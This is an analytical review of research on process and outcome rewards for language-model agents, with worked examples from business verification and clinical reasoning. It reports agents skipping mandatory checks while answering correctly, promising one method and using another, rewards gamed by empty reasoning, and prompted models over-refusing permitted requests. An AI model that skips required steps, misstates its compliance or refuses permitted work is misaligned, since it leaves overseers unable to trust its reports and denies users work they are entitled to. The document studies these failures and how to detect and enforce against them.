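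Their explanation is that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to make each statement true. Several comparisons fit this. Step error rose less in larger students from the same family, which presumably know more medicine. It went from 31.5% to 37.9% with 14 billion parameters and from 22.8% to 30.6% with 32 billion. A much weaker student, Mistral-7B, improved on both measures, apparently because it had so much to learn from the teacher. On grade-school science questions, where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer, step error barely changed. But several things differ in each comparison, so none isolates the mechanism.

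The result matters for developers who train one model on another's output and keep only the solutions with correct answers. In this case, more than a third of the judged steps in such solutions were false. The audit checked whether the written steps were true but did not check whether any steps a protocol requires were missing.

### Reasoning that disappeared under a format reward

A developer might try to protect the reasoning by rewarding the model for writing some. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did this with Qwen3-8B. The model read about two research ideas and predicted which had scored higher on a given benchmark. Its reward was

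R = ±3 (answer right or wrong) ± 0.5 (reasoning tag present or absent) ± 0.5 (answer label present or absent)

A correct answer with both markers earns 4, whether the reasoning between them is careful, repetitive or empty. The last two terms check only the format, although they look like a process reward.

Mule and colleagues used two variants of GRPO called DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a model that had first learned to imitate examples of reasoning. A prediction counted as accurate only if the model chose the right idea both when it was listed first and when it was listed second, so random guessing would score 25%.

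| Starting point | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | DAPO | 72.7% | Stopped partway through training |
| SFT on explanations taken from papers | DAPO | 71.4% | Coherent |
| SFT on reasoning written by GPT-5 | DAPO | 68.9% | Coherent |
| SFT on explanations taken from papers | Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | Shrank to superficial reasons |

The first two runs used the same method and reward, so the starting point made the difference. The reward mattered too. When Mule and colleagues penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model that had stopped reasoning began to repeat three or four sentences before its answer. (They also strengthened the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the length penalty may not explain the whole change.)

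Starting with supervised training did not guarantee sound reasoning either. In the Dr. GRPO run, the model began to justify its choices by calling one idea "more recent", even when neither description gave a date. These observations come from inspecting outputs rather than measuring rates, so it is unclear how common each behaviour was.

Accuracy hardly differed between the runs, and a model that Mule and colleagues trained to give only the answer scored higher than all of them, at 77.1%. Since the model could do well on this task without written reasoning, rewarding correct answers did little to preserve that reasoning.

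### A theory of shortcuts

Two preprints propose mathematical explanations for such failures. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a task into a causal feature C, which sound reasoning would use, and a shortcut feature S, which is only correlated with the right answer in training. In the bank's case, C could be the facts that establish who owns the company, and S tidy paperwork.

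Their argument assumes that C adds nothing to predicting the reward on the training cases once S is known (R ⊥ C | S), and that S is much easier to learn than C.

1. A model that uses only S can earn nearly the full reward.
2. A model that also uses C earns no more and is harder to train, so training tends to settle on S.
3. The resulting model contains no information about C beyond what S already provides.

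From this they derive a lower bound on the model's error in new situations:

error ≥ (1 − η) × δ

Here η is the share of situations in which the shortcut agrees with sound reasoning, and δ is the minimum average error in the rest. If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.05. Collecting more training cases of the same kind doesn't help, because it leaves η unchanged.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, the preference for easy features, which Chen and colleagues assume rather than prove. The third step is true by definition of any model that uses S alone. Chen and colleagues also measure difficulty by how many examples a model needs when it starts from random settings, but reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model that may already know the procedure. The results from supervised starts in Mule and colleagues' experiment suggest that this difference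 matters.

The bound concerns only wrong answers, so in regulated work it also doesn't cover skipped steps that leave the answer right. If tidy paperwork led to the right decision about every company, η would be 1 and the minimum error would be zero, even though the bank never checked an owner.

Chen and colleagues also argue that process rewards remove the shortcut, as long as a model using it cannot produce steps that pass inspection. The format reward above does not meet that condition, because empty reasoning passed.

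They tested models on 472 competition mathematics problems and on versions with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. After outcome-based training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 79.2% on the original problems to 43.6% on the altered ones. After process-based training, it fell only from 81.1% to 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The shortcut here was ordinary arithmetic, which the models had learned long before this training. Without results from before the training, we can't tell whether the outcome reward created the dependence on familiar rules or merely left it in place.

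### Whether broken promises are inevitable

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers models that agree to follow one method and then use another. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the method, minus the share in which the log shows it did. Shin claims in Theorem 1 that this gap is positive on average when training rewards text without observing behaviour.

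The theorem has three assumptions: what the user values depends on the model's behaviour, the reward depends only on the model's text, and the same text can accompany different behaviour. The proof has four steps.

1. A model can write "I will read each file individually" and then open fifty files separately or process them in one batch. The user values these differently, but a reward based on the text cannot.
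2. Among the texts that earn the highest reward, some therefore come with better behaviour than others.
3. A model can earn the maximum reward while serving the user worse than another model with the same reward.
4. Training rewards promises because they sound helpful, and the model takes the shortcut because it costs less. Promises therefore outnumber kept promises.

The first three steps establish only that the reward doesn't depend on behaviour. A model that keeps every promise, and so has no gap, could also earn the maximum reward. The claim of inevitability depends on the fourth step, which also assumes that training rewards promises and favours the behaviour that takes the least effort. Both premises are plausible, but they are missing from the list and Shin doesn't prove either. The theorem does support the claim that a text-only reward gives no protection against a gap.

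The theorem also doesn't apply to every outcome reward. Murphy and Saenz's reward, for instance, was based on what the agent did, and Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover rewards based on tool logs.

Shin also ran experiments on six models from 2024 and 2025. Under the simplest prompt, none read 50 files individually in any of 60 sessions. With an explicit ban on batch reading, compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%.

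Compliance also varied by task. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, even though that task had no batch tool. Shin attributes the contrast to training that rewards detailed explanations and ignores the order of steps. That is a reasonable guess, but it is unconfirmed because Shin did not vary the reward used to train these models.

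### When the answer alone teaches the procedure

Chen and colleagues' first assumption also suggests that training on answers alone could teach a procedure when no easier method gives equally good answers on the training cases. If a shortcut gets enough of those cases wrong, the model needs a better method to earn the full reward.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives related conditions under which a model that judges whether solutions are correct must include information about the steps in its written reasoning. This holds when the judge is usually right, the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the final answer is right, and the judge can't tell whether it is right without working through the solution. The guarantee weakens when the steps determine the result only loosely. The result fits the finding by Uesato and colleagues that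 a reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check arithmetic steps.

A reward for correct answers teaches sound reasoning more strongly when the shortcut gives wrong answers more often. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) uses a parity task, where a model must determine whether selected digits in a random string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. A model that picks a wrong digit still gets the right answer half the time, so it is often rewarded for faulty reasoning. But over many strings, sound reasoning scores 50 percentage points higher than faulty reasoning. In the bank's case, opening every account is right 95% of the time, so even a perfect ownership check adds only 5 percentage points.

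A developer can raise that figure by choosing different training cases. If half the companies had disqualifying owners and nothing else in the application revealed this, opening every account would be right only half the time. The agent would have a strong reason to check, even without a process reward. But if long-established companies were always honest in training, the agent could still learn to skip the check for them, which the rule forbids.

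A model that learns a full procedure may later shorten it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on an artificial grammar. The model first learned to combine simple steps into procedures, which solved problems the original model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. It then learned to compress several steps into one while keeping the result valid. This compression is useful in mathematics, but a bank that must document each check could not accept it.

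Training can also fail to find the procedure even when there is no easier way to earn the reward. Murphy and Saenz's diagnosis agents stopped asking questions too early, although a more thorough policy would have earned a higher reward.

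## Required checks skipped in business verification, and enforced at run time

A firm that uses a language model often had no part in training it and can't change the reward, but it does control the instructions, tools and software around the model. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether that control is enough to make agents follow a required procedure. They ran four models on office procedures from 13 business areas, for a total of 15,475 attempts. On a business-verification task, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. Giving the models the procedure one step at a time removed nearly all of these answers, but three of the four models then made fewer correct decisions overall.

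### The task and a skipped check

The procedures come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark that turns standard operating procedures, the written instructions firms give staff for routine work, into more than 2,000 test cases for agents. Industry experts drafted the procedures. A language model refined them and generated the case data and the tools, and the experts checked the results. The tools are mock-ups that return prepared answers.

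In the "know your business" procedure, an agent examines a company and decides whether to approve it, escalate it or ask for more information. The agent has eight tools. Its checks cover the company's registration, tax number, licence, offshore links, matches on sanctions lists, and signs that it is a shell company (one with no real business). The public version of the task has 90 companies.

Scoring an agent on accuracy gives it almost no reason to run the sanctions check. An agent that reads an ordinary-looking company profile may approve the company without searching the sanctions lists. None of the 32 companies whose correct label is "approve" has a match, so skipping the search causes no errors on them. Companies that do have a match are nearly always suspected shell companies too, so an agent that has already looked for signs of a shell company gains little accuracy from the search.

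### Grounded task success

Schabert and Peters used the execution trace to see which tools the agent called in each attempt. If N is the set of tools that the procedure calls for and C is the set that the agent called, then

coverage = |C ∩ N| ÷ |N|

which is the share of the expected tools that the agent used. An attempt counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded task success is the share of all attempts that are both correct and adherent. A correct answer from an attempt with lower coverage is ungrounded.

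Here are five invented attempts at a procedure with eight tools.

| Attempt | Expected tools called | Coverage | Decision | Adds to accuracy | Adds to grounded task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.0 | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.375 | Right | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Right | Yes | No |
| 5 | 7 | 0.875 | Wrong | No | No |

Accuracy is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, and grounded task success is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Half of the correct answers are ungrounded.

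The gap on the real task was about as large. Kimi K2.5, which Schabert and Peters rank as the most capable of their four models, was right about 71 of the 90 companies (79% accuracy), but 34 of those answers were ungrounded, so its grounded task success was 41%.

Schabert and Peters describe these answers as produced without a single one of the prescribed tools, but their measure also counts an attempt as ungrounded if it called three of the eight tools. So the models skipped more than half of the checks in these cases, and perhaps all of them in some. Business verification was the worst of the 12 procedures. Across all 12, ungrounded correct answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Schabert and Peters tested finished models, so their results don't show whether outcome rewards taught the models to take these shortcuts.

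### Clearer instructions and more shortcuts

For their main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures in the style of RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standard that defines words such as MUST and SHOULD. In early trials, adding those words alone hardly helped. The version that worked also named the exact tool for each step, stated the threshold for each decision and spelled out the unusual cases. A preliminary study measured the effect on one model, DeepSeek V3.2.

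| How the model received the procedure | Accuracy | Grounded task success | Ungrounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Original text with tool information added | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Rewritten text | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Rewritten text, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

Rewriting raised accuracy by 21.8 percentage points and grounded task success by 17.8. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from attempts that used at least half the expected tools, presumably because the model no longer had to guess which tool or cut-off a step required. The other 4 points came from attempts that took shortcuts, using fewer than half the expected tools.

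Schabert and Peters attribute these shortcuts to the added detail, which let the model infer answers without calling tools. Suppose the original instruction is to judge whether a company's risk is high, and the new one is to call a risk tool and escalate any score above 0.7. The explicit threshold makes the procedure easier to follow, but it also lets an agent that can guess the score from the application apply the cut-off without calling the tool.

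DeepSeek V3.2 also skipped a required check in a warehouse procedure that Schabert and Peters excluded from the main results. It was supposed to call a tool to find out whether a package's barcode was valid. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it instead read a field in the case data that already recorded whether the barcode matched, and it scored 57%. When it received the procedure step by step, it used the tool and scored 45%, partly because the tool was faulty and contradicted the reference labels in 62 of 150 cases. Choosing the more accurate version would therefore have meant choosing the one that skipped the check.

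The gain from rewriting the procedures may be smaller on new cases. Schabert and Peters corrected the procedures for four business areas after pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for evaluation, so the corrected procedures may fit those tasks unusually well.

### Releasing one step at a time

The main experiment compared two ways of giving the models the same rewritten procedures. In one, the whole text was in the prompt. In the other, a server released it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools.

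1. The agent calls a tool that returns the first step.
2. It carries out that step, usually by calling another tool.
3. It reports what it did and found in a structured record.
4. The server returns the next step.

The agent cannot see later steps. The server moves on when the agent reports that it has finished, so a model could write the report without doing the work. The four models rarely did this, and ungrounded correct answers fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% of attempts for every model.

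| Model | Adherent attempts | Grounded task success | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

Ministral, a small model with 8 billion parameters, gained the most. With the full text in its prompt, it often lost track of the procedure, but it could carry out the steps when given them one at a time. Only 2.3 points of its 6.5-point gain in grounded task success came from more correct answers. The rest came from grounded answers replacing correct but ungrounded ones.

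The larger models already followed most procedures from the prompt. Step-by-step delivery removed their shortcuts, and without them the models reached fewer correct answers. The counts for business verification, out of 90 companies per model, clearly show this drop.

| Model | Correct, whole text in prompt | Of these, ungrounded | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
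| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Kimi went from 37 grounded correct answers to 54, so more thorough checking helped it. DeepSeek went from 37 to 35, and its accuracy dropped from 81% to 39%. The benchmark's labels may explain part of DeepSeek's decline. Under the original procedure, the agent must escalate any company that triggers a risk check, but all 34 companies labelled "awaiting information" are suspected shell companies. An agent that runs every check and follows that rule therefore gets those 34 wrong. It is unclear whether the rewritten procedure resolves this conflict.

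Results also varied with the structure of the procedure. Grounded task success rose by an average of 39.8 points on a fraud-detection procedure that the models had followed poorly when it was in the prompt. It fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 points on the harder of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. Both procedures branch, so the right next step depends on earlier results, and an agent that sees only one step at a time can't look ahead to see which details will matter.

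An agent in this position also can't correct a badly written step. In pilot runs, a customer-service procedure described when to escalate a complaint before describing when to mark it as resolved, and the agent escalated cases it should have closed. The step records revealed the problem, and reversing the order cut the accuracy penalty from 14 points to 4. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the same mistake would have appeared only as a wrong final answer.

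Step-by-step delivery made each attempt 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, because the system sent the growing conversation back to the model at every step. Each attempt also took more than twice as long.

### Half the checks count as compliance

Coverage is a rough measure of process fidelity. In a procedure with eight expected tools, an agent passes by calling four, so it can skip the sanctions search and still count as adherent. Coverage also doesn't measure the order of the calls, their arguments or whether the agent used the results, so an agent can still pass if it approves a company before looking it up or looks up the wrong company.

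Step-by-step delivery raised adherence for all four models at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. But when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, it lowered adherence for two of them, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

This reversal doesn't establish that the two models skipped more mandatory checks. Some cases legitimately end early, and the benchmark doesn't list which tools each case requires. For two branching procedures, Schabert and Peters estimated the list from the tools that most correct attempts used when the whole text was in the prompt, which favours that condition. When they used correct step-by-step attempts instead, the comparison favoured the step-by-step condition by a similar margin. They conclude that the drop in ungrounded answers holds for Ministral but depends on the definition used for the three larger models.

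A regulated firm would instead have to list the mandatory checks for each kind of case and require every one of them. Requiring only half of the tools could leave out a mandatory check, and requiring all of them would be too strict if some are optional.

### Blocking a call that breaks a rule

Software can also enforce order and limits by inspecting each tool call before it runs. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) wrote rules such as "no refund before a policy check" or "at most two transfers" as formal contracts. A program tracks every contract as the agent works, blocks any call that would break one, and can tell the agent what to do first.

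Xiao and colleagues tested the method on *SOPBench* (2025), which is different from the similarly named benchmark by Nandi and colleagues. In *SOPBench*, an agent handles customer requests that a policy either permits or forbids. Without the policy, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted requests but stopped only 32% of forbidden ones. With the policy in the prompt, it stopped 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted ones, because it refused too often. A second model that judged every call stopped 98% of forbidden requests but let through only 24% of permitted ones. With contracts, the agent completed 90% of permitted requests and stopped 98% of forbidden ones. A weaker model stopped only 45% of forbidden requests with the policy in the prompt, but still stopped 98% with contracts.

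A contract covers only what someone has written into it. Xiao and colleagues also replayed logs from 23 models on the same benchmark, and the contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. They missed nearly all of the rest because the contracts lacked the necessary rules, so the 98% from the live test may be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

Counting broken rules can also mislead, because a single count treats a message-format error like a missed identity check. A firm would want to know which rule its agent had broken. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. Each time, it broke a rule in at least one of the four attempts. But the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. When that rule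 is excluded, all four attempts were correct and compliant on 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks.

### Editing the reasoning about sudden hearing loss

Much clinical reasoning involves no tool call that a program could block. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (*Answer Engineering*, 2026) instead enforced a protocol within the written reasoning by changing the text as the model produced it.

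The test was to choose between two kinds of hearing loss. In sudden sensorineural hearing loss, the inner ear or its nerve has failed, and the patient needs urgent treatment, which in this test meant steroids. In conductive hearing loss, something blocks sound on its way to the inner ear, and steroids are the wrong treatment. A doctor can tell the two apart with a tuning fork. In the Weber test, the doctor places the fork on the middle of the head, and the sound seems louder in the good ear if the loss is sensorineural but in the bad ear if it is conductive. The Rinne test compares sound carried by air with sound carried by bone, and a positive result (air is louder) counts against conductive loss.

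Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia generated 1,000 cases of each kind from templates and gave them to Meditron3-8B, a medical model. An answer to a sensorineural case counted as compliant if it explicitly recommended steroids. In a conductive case, recommending them made the answer non-compliant.

| Method | Compliant, sudden sensorineural | Compliant, conductive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided answer | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
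| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Prompting for reasoning more than halved compliance on the target condition. If the criterion worked as described, the model recommended steroids in 98.4% of conductive cases without guidance and in 41.1% with the reasoning prompt. The prompt made the model less likely to recommend steroids to any patient. Under both methods, it recommended them more often to patients who didn't need them than to those who did. A model that recommended steroids to everyone would have averaged 50%, better than either method.

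The transcripts suggest why. In one case, the patient had lost hearing in the left ear and the Weber sound was louder in the right, which points to sensorineural loss, but the model concluded that the loss was conductive. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia also found that the model often named a diagnosis before interpreting the tests, then cited them as support. Asking such a model to write more steps doesn't make it read the tests correctly. This explanation is based on the outputs they inspected, and they did not test it separately.

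The edits rely on the fact that a language model chooses each new word from the text so far, including any text that a program has changed. Each rule has a pattern that triggers it, a stretch of text that it may alter and a set of permitted changes. There are three kinds of edit:

- **Roll back.** If the model infers conductive loss from a Weber sound in the opposite ear, the program deletes the inference, has the model generate alternatives and keeps the most probable one that breaks no rule.
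- **Replace.** If the model writes "sensorineural hearing loss" for a sudden case, the program adds the missing word "sudden".
- **Insert.** After that diagnosis, the program adds that the condition requires urgent treatment.

The rules also forbid the model to name either diagnosis before it has interpreted the tests. None of them inserts a recommendation for steroids.

Compared with the reasoning prompt, the edits corrected 610 of the 1,000 sensorineural cases and made 26 correct answers wrong. In the conductive cases, they corrected 200 and made 10 wrong. Both groups improved, so the rules did more than push the model towards steroids. The different kinds of edit also depended on each other. Accuracy on the sensorineural cases was 40.3% with only the rejection of bad inferences, 33.7% with only the replacement and insertion of text, and 83.5% with all of them together. The program intervened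 about 17 times per sensorineural case and made each answer take 2.8 times as long.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia call their measure protocol adherence, but it depends only on the treatment recommended at the end, so it measures outcome accuracy. They didn't measure how often the finished reasoning contained every required step. Edited text is also weak evidence of how the model reasoned. In one transcript, the model began with the same premature diagnosis three times in a row, and the program removed it each time, so the final version has a more orderly opening. The rules covered a single decision in cases built from templates, and a protocol with many interacting decisions would need far more rules.

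### Skipping a step and losing the way

A model may depart from a procedure because it takes a shortcut or because it can't find the right steps. The business-verification procedure is only about 1,400 tokens long, so length alone is a poor explanation for the skipped checks. By contrast, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, studied an agent that has to work through manuals of hundreds or thousands of pages.

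One task was to assign diagnosis codes to 1,000 hospital discharge summaries, using reference works that total 3,366 pages. The other was to calculate the offence level, a number that helps determine the sentence, in 200 US federal criminal cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, received the manuals in four different ways. At best, it produced exactly the right set of codes in 1% of hospital cases and the right offence level in 15.5% of criminal cases.

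Requiring an exact match is a strict test because the average hospital case has almost 13 codes and human coders don't always agree. But GPT-5 also did poorly with partial credit, finding at most 37% of the correct codes.

Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts for the first visible error in each. In 38, the agent's decisions didn't fit together, usually because it had entered the wrong part of the manual early and continued consistently from there. The first error in the other 12 was an omission. The agent stopped too soon in 7 and missed a required element in 5. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent can consult a manual at length and still fail to carry out the procedure. For example, a patient admitted for chemotherapy needs the code for the chemotherapy visit listed before the code for the cancer, but an agent may look up the cancer code correctly and never reach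 the rule about the visit.

Dividing the work did not solve this. In one of the four set-ups, separate workers handled stages such as searching the index and auditing the final codes, each seeing only the material for its own stage. This set-up matched exactly in 0.7% of hospital cases and 14.5% of criminal cases. A content filter had cut short 35 of the 200 criminal cases, and without those the criminal figure would be about 18%. Unlike the agents that Schabert and Peters tested, these workers still had to find their own route through the manual. A server could supply the right next step only if someone had first turned the manual's branches into software, which would mean automating much of the task by other means.

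### What enforcement and training can each secure

Enforcement at run time can rule out an action that training can only make less likely. For example, a bank's software can block a company's new account until the log contains a register search for that company, whatever the model learned in training. A firm can also enforce a rule on a model it cannot retrain, and when the rule changes, it can edit the check and apply it to the next case.

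But a program that requires a search can't make the agent use the result. Training can encourage the agent to use it, if in enough training cases the correct decision depends on what the search finds. Training can also improve how an agent chooses between branches, interprets vague wording and handles cases that no rule covers.

An agent also has to learn to recover when a contract correctly blocks a call. In the healthcare tasks that Xiao and colleagues ran, contracts lowered the share of permitted requests that the agent completed from 90% to 83%, because it did not try again after being told that a call had been blocked. Developers can use the same rules for enforcement and training, since a program that detects violations can also produce a compliance score to use as a reward.

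## Scoring written clinical reasoning

A program can check a log to confirm that an agent called a required tool, but no such log exists for a doctor's reasons for ordering or refusing a scan. To reward good clinical reasoning, a developer needs a way to score text. One approach compares the model's reasoning with an expert's reasoning about the same case. Another uses a judge model to check each step against written criteria. Both have raised accuracy in experiments, but the scorers overlook many errors, including skipped prerequisites and missing safety checks, so training does little to discourage those errors.

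### Resemblance to expert reasoning

The American College of Radiology publishes guidelines on when to use each kind of medical scan. For each version of a condition, its expert panels rate the possible scans as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and explain why. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, trained a model to give both the rating and the reasons. They collected about 1,800 ratings covering 30 conditions and held back 30% for testing. A second language model, with human oversight, condensed each panel's explanation into short factual claims, which served as the reference reasoning.

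They trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. Every version earned a format reward of 1 for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The simplest version also earned 1 for the correct rating. A second version had the same rewards, but its prompt also included summaries of the studies that the guideline cites. A third also had the summaries and earned an extra score between 0 and 1 from a small judge model, which compared its reasoning with the reference for shared concepts, logical consistency and use of evidence.

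The last version also had the studies, but instead of the answer reward it earned

reward = c × (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, gⱼ)

where c is 1 if the rating is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of sentences in the reference. Each eᵢ is the embedding of a reference sentence, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each gⱼ is the embedding of a sentence the model wrote. The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In other words, the program finds the closest match for every reference sentence and averages the similarities.

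Multiplying by c is a form of answer gating, because even good reasoning gets no credit if the rating is wrong. Suppose two of four rollouts give the correct rating, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the other two are wrong. Ignoring the format reward, the advantages are +1.39, +0.51, −0.95 and −0.95, so training still reinforces the reasoning that scored 0.5. If all four ratings are correct, the advantages depend only on similarity, and rollouts with below-average similarity get a negative advantage.

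The results below use two averages of the F1 scores for the three ratings. Macro F1 weights the ratings equally, while weighted F1 weights each by how common it is.

| Training | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Reasoning, scored by a judge model | Reasoning, overlap in medical terms | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | 33.5% | 37.1% | 5.64 / 10 | 37.9% | 1.0 |
| Answer reward, with studies | 45.6% | 56.6% | 7.28 / 10 | 61.2% | 1.2 |
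| Answer and judge-model rewards, with studies | 52.7% | 65.6% | 7.57 / 10 | 65.4% | 1.8 |
| Similarity reward, with studies | 51.6% | 65.6% | 7.67 / 10 | 65.5% | 1.3 |

Tziakouri and Menolascina highlight an 18-point gain in macro F1 for the similarity reward, but 12 of those points came from adding the studies to the prompt. The fair comparison is with the second row, over which the reasoning rewards added 6 to 7 points. The simplest version also started low, with a weighted F1 of 37.1%. A program that always answered "usually not appropriate" would score about 50%, because about 64% of the ratings are in that category.

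Most of the improvement in the reasoning scores also came from adding the studies. This raised the judge's score by 1.64 points, and the reasoning rewards then raised it by only another 0.3 to 0.4. Both measures of reasoning are automatic and resemble the rewards, so they probably share some of the rewards' weaknesses.

The reasoning rewards helped somewhat less on four conditions that were absent from training. When the prompt included the guideline's own studies, macro F1 was 40.5% with the answer reward, 46.6% with the judge-model reward and 44.5% with the similarity reward.

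### When a missing "no" costs nothing

Similar sentences can have opposite meanings, so a score based on shared words can rank a contradiction above a correct paraphrase. Suppose an expert wrote "There is no evidence of fracture" and the model wrote "There is evidence of fracture". As a crude substitute for an embedding, a program can count the words the sentences share. The expert's sentence has six words and contains all five of the model's, so their cosine is 5 ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.91. A correct paraphrase, "No fracture is visible", shares three of its four words with the expert's sentence and scores 3 ÷ √(6 × 4) = 0.61.

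Learned embeddings represent meaning better than word counts do, but they may still place two sentences that differ only by a "no" close together, because the sentences share a topic and almost all their words. Tziakouri and Menolascina did not test negation, though they acknowledge that both kinds of reasoning reward may overlook logical errors. Answer gating helps only if the mistake changes the rating, so a model that misstates a finding but still gives the correct rating can earn nearly the full reward.

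The formula also fails to penalize extra sentences, even false ones, because each reference sentence needs only one good match. Writing more gives the model more chances to match the reference.

### Checking each step against criteria

A scorer that has criteria for a good reasoning step doesn't need reference reasoning for each case. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the criteria in *FaithMed* from evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to answer medical exam questions with a tool that searches research abstracts, textbooks and guidelines. At each step the model writes some reasoning and then either searches or answers.

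| Criterion | Steps it applies to | Example of what the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | The model names the details of the case that decide the answer |
| Acquire | Any step that searches | The search keeps a crucial detail, such as the patient being a child |
| Appraise | Any step that follows search results | The cited passage supports the claim |
| Apply | Any step that follows search results | The model checks that the passage fits this patient |
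| Assess | The step that gives the answer | The model tests its first idea before committing to it |

A step can count under more than one criterion. A first step that includes a search counts under both Ask and Acquire, and an answer that follows a search counts under Appraise, Apply and Assess. Each criterion has three yes-or-no questions, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answers all the questions that apply to the step.

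Zhang and colleagues began with 26 questions and tried them on 300 sample solutions. They merged questions that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the solutions passed. A medical expert edited the final 15. This procedure keeps questions that distinguish between solutions, which is sensible for training in general but risky for a mandatory step. If nearly every sample solution included an allergy check, the procedure would remove the question about allergies, and the model could then skip the check without lowering its score.

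A step's score also depends on the information the model already has, since evidence is easier to apply after a good search. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare steps taken in similar situations. They group all the first steps for a question together, and group each later step with others that follow nearly identical search results.

Suppose four rollouts have found the same passage about treating leprosy, which recommends different drugs depending on how many patches the patient has. One rollout compares the passage with the patient's four patches, and the other three do not. On the question about whether the evidence fits the patient, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the steps tie on every other question, the careful step gets a process advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The total for each step is

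advantage = outcome advantage of the rollout + 0.05 × process advantage of the step

The factor of 0.05 limits the effect of the process reward. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question. If some are right and some are wrong, each rollout's outcome advantage has an absolute value of at least 0.38, while the process term in a group of eight steps can't exceed 0.13. A careless step in a correct rollout therefore keeps a positive advantage. But if all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, only the process reward affects training, so training still rewards better steps even when the model already answers well.

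### What the process reward added

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. In the last two columns, the model first imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after SFT | 4B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome, plus one process score for the whole rollout | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
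| Outcome, plus a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without SFT, removing the process reward lowers the smaller model's score by 6.8 points and the larger one's by 4.7. With SFT, the drops are only 1.1 and 2.1 points, so SFT may teach some of the same behaviour as the process reward. The gains also varied by benchmark. Just over half of the larger model's average gain came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On another benchmark, accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

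A single process score for the whole rollout barely improved accuracy, and it reduced accuracy when used after SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit, because an early search is rewarded or penalized based on how well the model appraises evidence several steps later.

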